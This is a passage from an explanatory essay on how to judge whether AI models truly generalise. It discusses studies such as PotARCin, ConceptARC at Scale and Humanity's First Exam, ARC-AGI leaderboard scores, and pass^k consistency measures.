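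It is unclear how much the models differ from people in this respect. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of mistakes that they think no one who understood the concept would make, but they did not measure how often people who can define a concept fail to apply it. Many people can define a sonnet but would struggle to write one. The models also differed greatly from one another. In a separate test, each model judged examples it had produced itself. GPT-4o scored 0.64 and the reasoning model o3-mini scored 0.03, on a scale where 1 means that a model's judgements were no more consistent than guesses.

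PotARCin applies the same idea to 400 grid puzzles from the public training set of ARC-AGI-1. For each puzzle, a model has to write a program for the rule, judge whether new pairs of grids follow it, invent a pair that does, repair a faulty pair, and work backwards from a result to a possible starting grid. Five leading models solved 63 to 89 per cent of the puzzles in the usual way, but passed all five of these tasks on only 21 to 58 per cent.

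Some of this drop comes from requiring a model to pass all five tasks. A model with an independent 85 per cent chance of passing each task would pass all five only 44 per cent of the time. The models scored 7 to 19 percentage points higher than this kind of calculation predicts, because a puzzle that was easy in one task tended to be easy in the others.

Beger and colleagues also checked whether five different tasks reveal more failures than one task repeated five times. On 20 puzzles for which GPT-5.4 had passed everything, the five different tasks exposed a failure in 25.5 per cent of trials, and repetition did so in 20.2 per cent. Variety helped, but most of the failures were of a kind that repetition would also have exposed.

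They also point out that models contradicted their own programs. When a model had written a correct program but gave a wrong answer in another task, the two agreed only 21.1 per cent of the time. Low agreement is expected here, because a correct program will nearly always disagree with a wrong answer, but the result does confirm that models made mistakes on puzzles whose rule they had already formulated correctly. A model that can explain the rule for century years but still gives Sunday as the day for 14 March 2105 would be making the same kind of mistake.

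### Puzzles built to be new

Stored answers don't help with a question that is really new. François Chollet created the ARC-AGI series on this principle, starting with the grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 in 2019. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* contrasts the first two versions, which are passive puzzles, with ARC-AGI-3, in which an agent must adapt to unfamiliar interactive environments. The agent is not told the rules or the goal.

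Scores have risen very quickly, according to the 4 December contest results reported in *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). The figures for GPT-6 Astra come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and a news report by EconoTimes (2026).

| Test | System | Score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | Best contest entry, 2025 | 24.03% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Best contest entry, 2026 | 91.25% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Best contest entry, 2026 | 72.56% |
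| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra, standard set-up | 62.7% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra, provider's adapter | 99.9% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6.2 Astra, provider's adapter | 100% |

The same model scored 62.7 or 99.9 per cent depending on how the testers connected it to the games. Memory seems to be an important reason for the difference. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tripled its score when it could keep its previous reasoning and condense a long history. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level in the official set-up, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels with these settings. The low scores had therefore understated what the model could do.

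A high score on new puzzles makes answer lookup unlikely, but it does not show which other strategy the system used. The system's working records can be more informative. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 87.22 on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56 on ARC-AGI-3 on the contest's public leaderboards. For the grid puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, several agents write and test programs that transform the grids. In the ARC-AGI-3 games, agents try short sequences of moves to test their guesses about the rules, and keep files of the rules they have confirmed and the guesses they have ruled out. A grid program may still implement an unintended rule that happens to fit the examples, but anyone can run it on further grids to see where it fails.

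Novelty is also a matter of degree. The puzzles may be new, but the format has been public for years, and Beger and colleagues note that the developers of o3 and Claude Opus 4.6 reportedly trained them on public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. For *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) generated 1,600 new puzzles based on the concepts in ConceptARC, whose own puzzles have been online since 2023. Eight open models averaged 54.4 per cent on the old puzzles and 31.2 per cent on the new ones. Contamination may explain part of the gap, but some of the new puzzles may also be harder. In the new counting puzzles, for example, the solver has to draw the count as stripes over the original grid instead of as separate bars.

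Each new puzzle has ten test grids, compared with three in ConceptARC. Qwen3.5-27B, the best model, solved 63.5 per cent of the grids. It solved at least one grid in 93.2 per cent of the puzzles, but all ten in only 23.2 per cent. If Mondorf and colleagues had used only one test grid per puzzle, they would have credited the model with many rules it could not apply reliably.

The puzzles may be part of the problem, because three examples can fit several rules. A small network solved all ten test grids in 2 per cent of the puzzles when trained on three examples of each, and in 58.3 per cent when trained on 24.

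### Sixteen right answers in a row

Researchers can measure consistency directly by giving a model the same task several times. Pass@k is the share of tasks the model solves at least once in *k* attempts, and pass^k is the share it solves in all *k*. If every attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, these are 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* and *p*^*k*. For *p* = 0.97 and four attempts, pass@4 is above 99.99 per cent and pass^4 is 88.5 per cent.

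Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, applied such measures to elementary questions. Google DeepMind released their benchmark of 544 prompts in November 2026. One task is to count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. Another is to name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The prompts form 136 families of four. Each family has one original question and three variations with different wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

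The top five of the 18 models were right in 96 to 98 per cent of single attempts. All five scored 100 per cent on family pass@4, but they averaged 85.8 per cent on family pass^4 (range 80.5 to 92.4).

To pass a family under family pass^4, a model must answer all four related prompts correctly on all four attempts, which makes sixteen right answers. A weaker requirement of one right answer to each prompt would not fit the published scores. Allowing for rounding, each of the five models was wrong in at most 4.5 per cent of attempts. With only four answers per family, at most 4 × 4.5 = 18 per cent of the families could contain a mistake, so no model could score below 82 per cent, but the lowest score was 80.5 per cent.

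We can compare the average with what independent errors would produce at an accuracy of 97 per cent:

| Requirement | Expected score with independent errors |
|---|---|
| Four right answers | 0.97⁴ = 88.5% |
| Sixteen right answers | 0.97¹⁶ = 61.4% |
| Actual average of the top five on family pass^4 | 85.8% |

The actual average should be compared with the figure for sixteen answers, although it is close to the figure for four. The models did far better than they would have if their errors were independent, so their mistakes must cluster in relatively few families. At an error rate of 3 per cent, a family of sixteen answers contains 0.48 mistakes on average. Only about 14 per cent of families contain any mistakes, and those families average about 3.4 each.

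A model that makes these mistakes might slip occasionally on all four versions of a question, which would suggest a sound strategy carried out unreliably. Or it might get one version wrong nearly every time, which would suggest a rule that fails on that version. Taking the most common of several answers would correct many of the scattered slips but not the repeated error. The family score is the same in both cases, so a tester needs the results for each prompt. If a family included the dates 2019, 2089 and 2105, a model using the four-year rule would fail only on 2105, where its answer would always be off by one day.

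Kelly and colleagues found that 73 per cent of the wrong answers involved visual perception, where extra reasoning helped much less than with text and symbols. Many of the failures may therefore come from misreading the picture, regardless of how the model would have used the right information.

The scores do not estimate how often models fail on easy questions in general, because the researchers selected for failure. They kept an original question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. They also selected questions for "shock value", meaning that a failure would look absurd in such a capable system. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the launch included a hackathon with $50,000 in prizes for finding more tasks that leading models fail. This approach finds weak spots efficiently, in keeping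 with the third condition of Geirhos and colleagues, but it makes failures more common in the test than in ordinary use.

### Comparing models with people

People rely on accidental cues too. Geirhos and colleagues note that people recognise objects faster in their usual surroundings, although the absence of those surroundings affects people much less than it affects neural networks. In a related effect in animals, called blocking, an animal that has learned that a flash of light predicts food sometimes fails to learn a second cue that predicts it equally well. Blocking resembles gradient starvation in neural networks.

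To compare people and models fairly, testers need to give the altered questions to both, with the same information and number of attempts. A person who was right 97 per cent of the time, with independent errors, would get sixteen answers in a row right only 61 per cent of the time, so it would be unfair to compare that person's accuracy on single answers with a model's family pass^4.

Researchers do not always collect the human data needed for such a comparison. Beger and colleagues wrote 50 new puzzles for PotARCin, and the models passed all five tasks on only 1 to 8 per cent of them. The researchers kept a puzzle if at least one of two or three colleagues solved it in the usual way. This showed that a person could solve each puzzle, but they did not measure how many people would pass all five tasks.

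Human performance also matters more for some tasks than for others. The calendar determines the weekday of 14 March 2105, so a model that gets it wrong is wrong even if most people would make the same mistake. In ConceptARC, however, several rules fit the examples, and the intended rule is the one the human designers had in mind. A model that finds another rule has not necessarily made an error of logic, but it has failed to generalise as people do, which is a problem if people have to predict what it will do next.

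### When reliability is enough

Someone who needs the weekdays of meetings over the next ten years could object that the strategy does not matter. The four-year rule will make no mistakes in that time, and they can measure reliability directly. A system that made one mistake per thousand questions would have only about a 5 per cent chance of answering 3,000 in a row correctly, so a run that long is good evidence of a lower error rate, however the system gets its answers. Similarly, the Swedish mammography trial showed a benefit without identifying which image features the software used.

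A correct method does not guarantee reliability. A model that uses the full calendar rule but makes errors in 3 per cent of its calculations is less useful for this century's dates than a simple program that adds a leap day every four years.

The objection is strong only when the questions in use resemble those in the test. 3,000 right answers about the years 2001 to 2025 are no evidence about 2105, just as good results at two hospitals did not show how the pneumonia classifier would do at a third. Testing at the third hospital would have revealed the problem, but someone would first have had to realise that the change of hospital mattered.

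Knowing the strategy helps a user decide which changes call for a new test. If the finance committee moves its meetings to Thursdays, a model that counts days will be unaffected, while one that relies on the committee's name will get every new meeting wrong.
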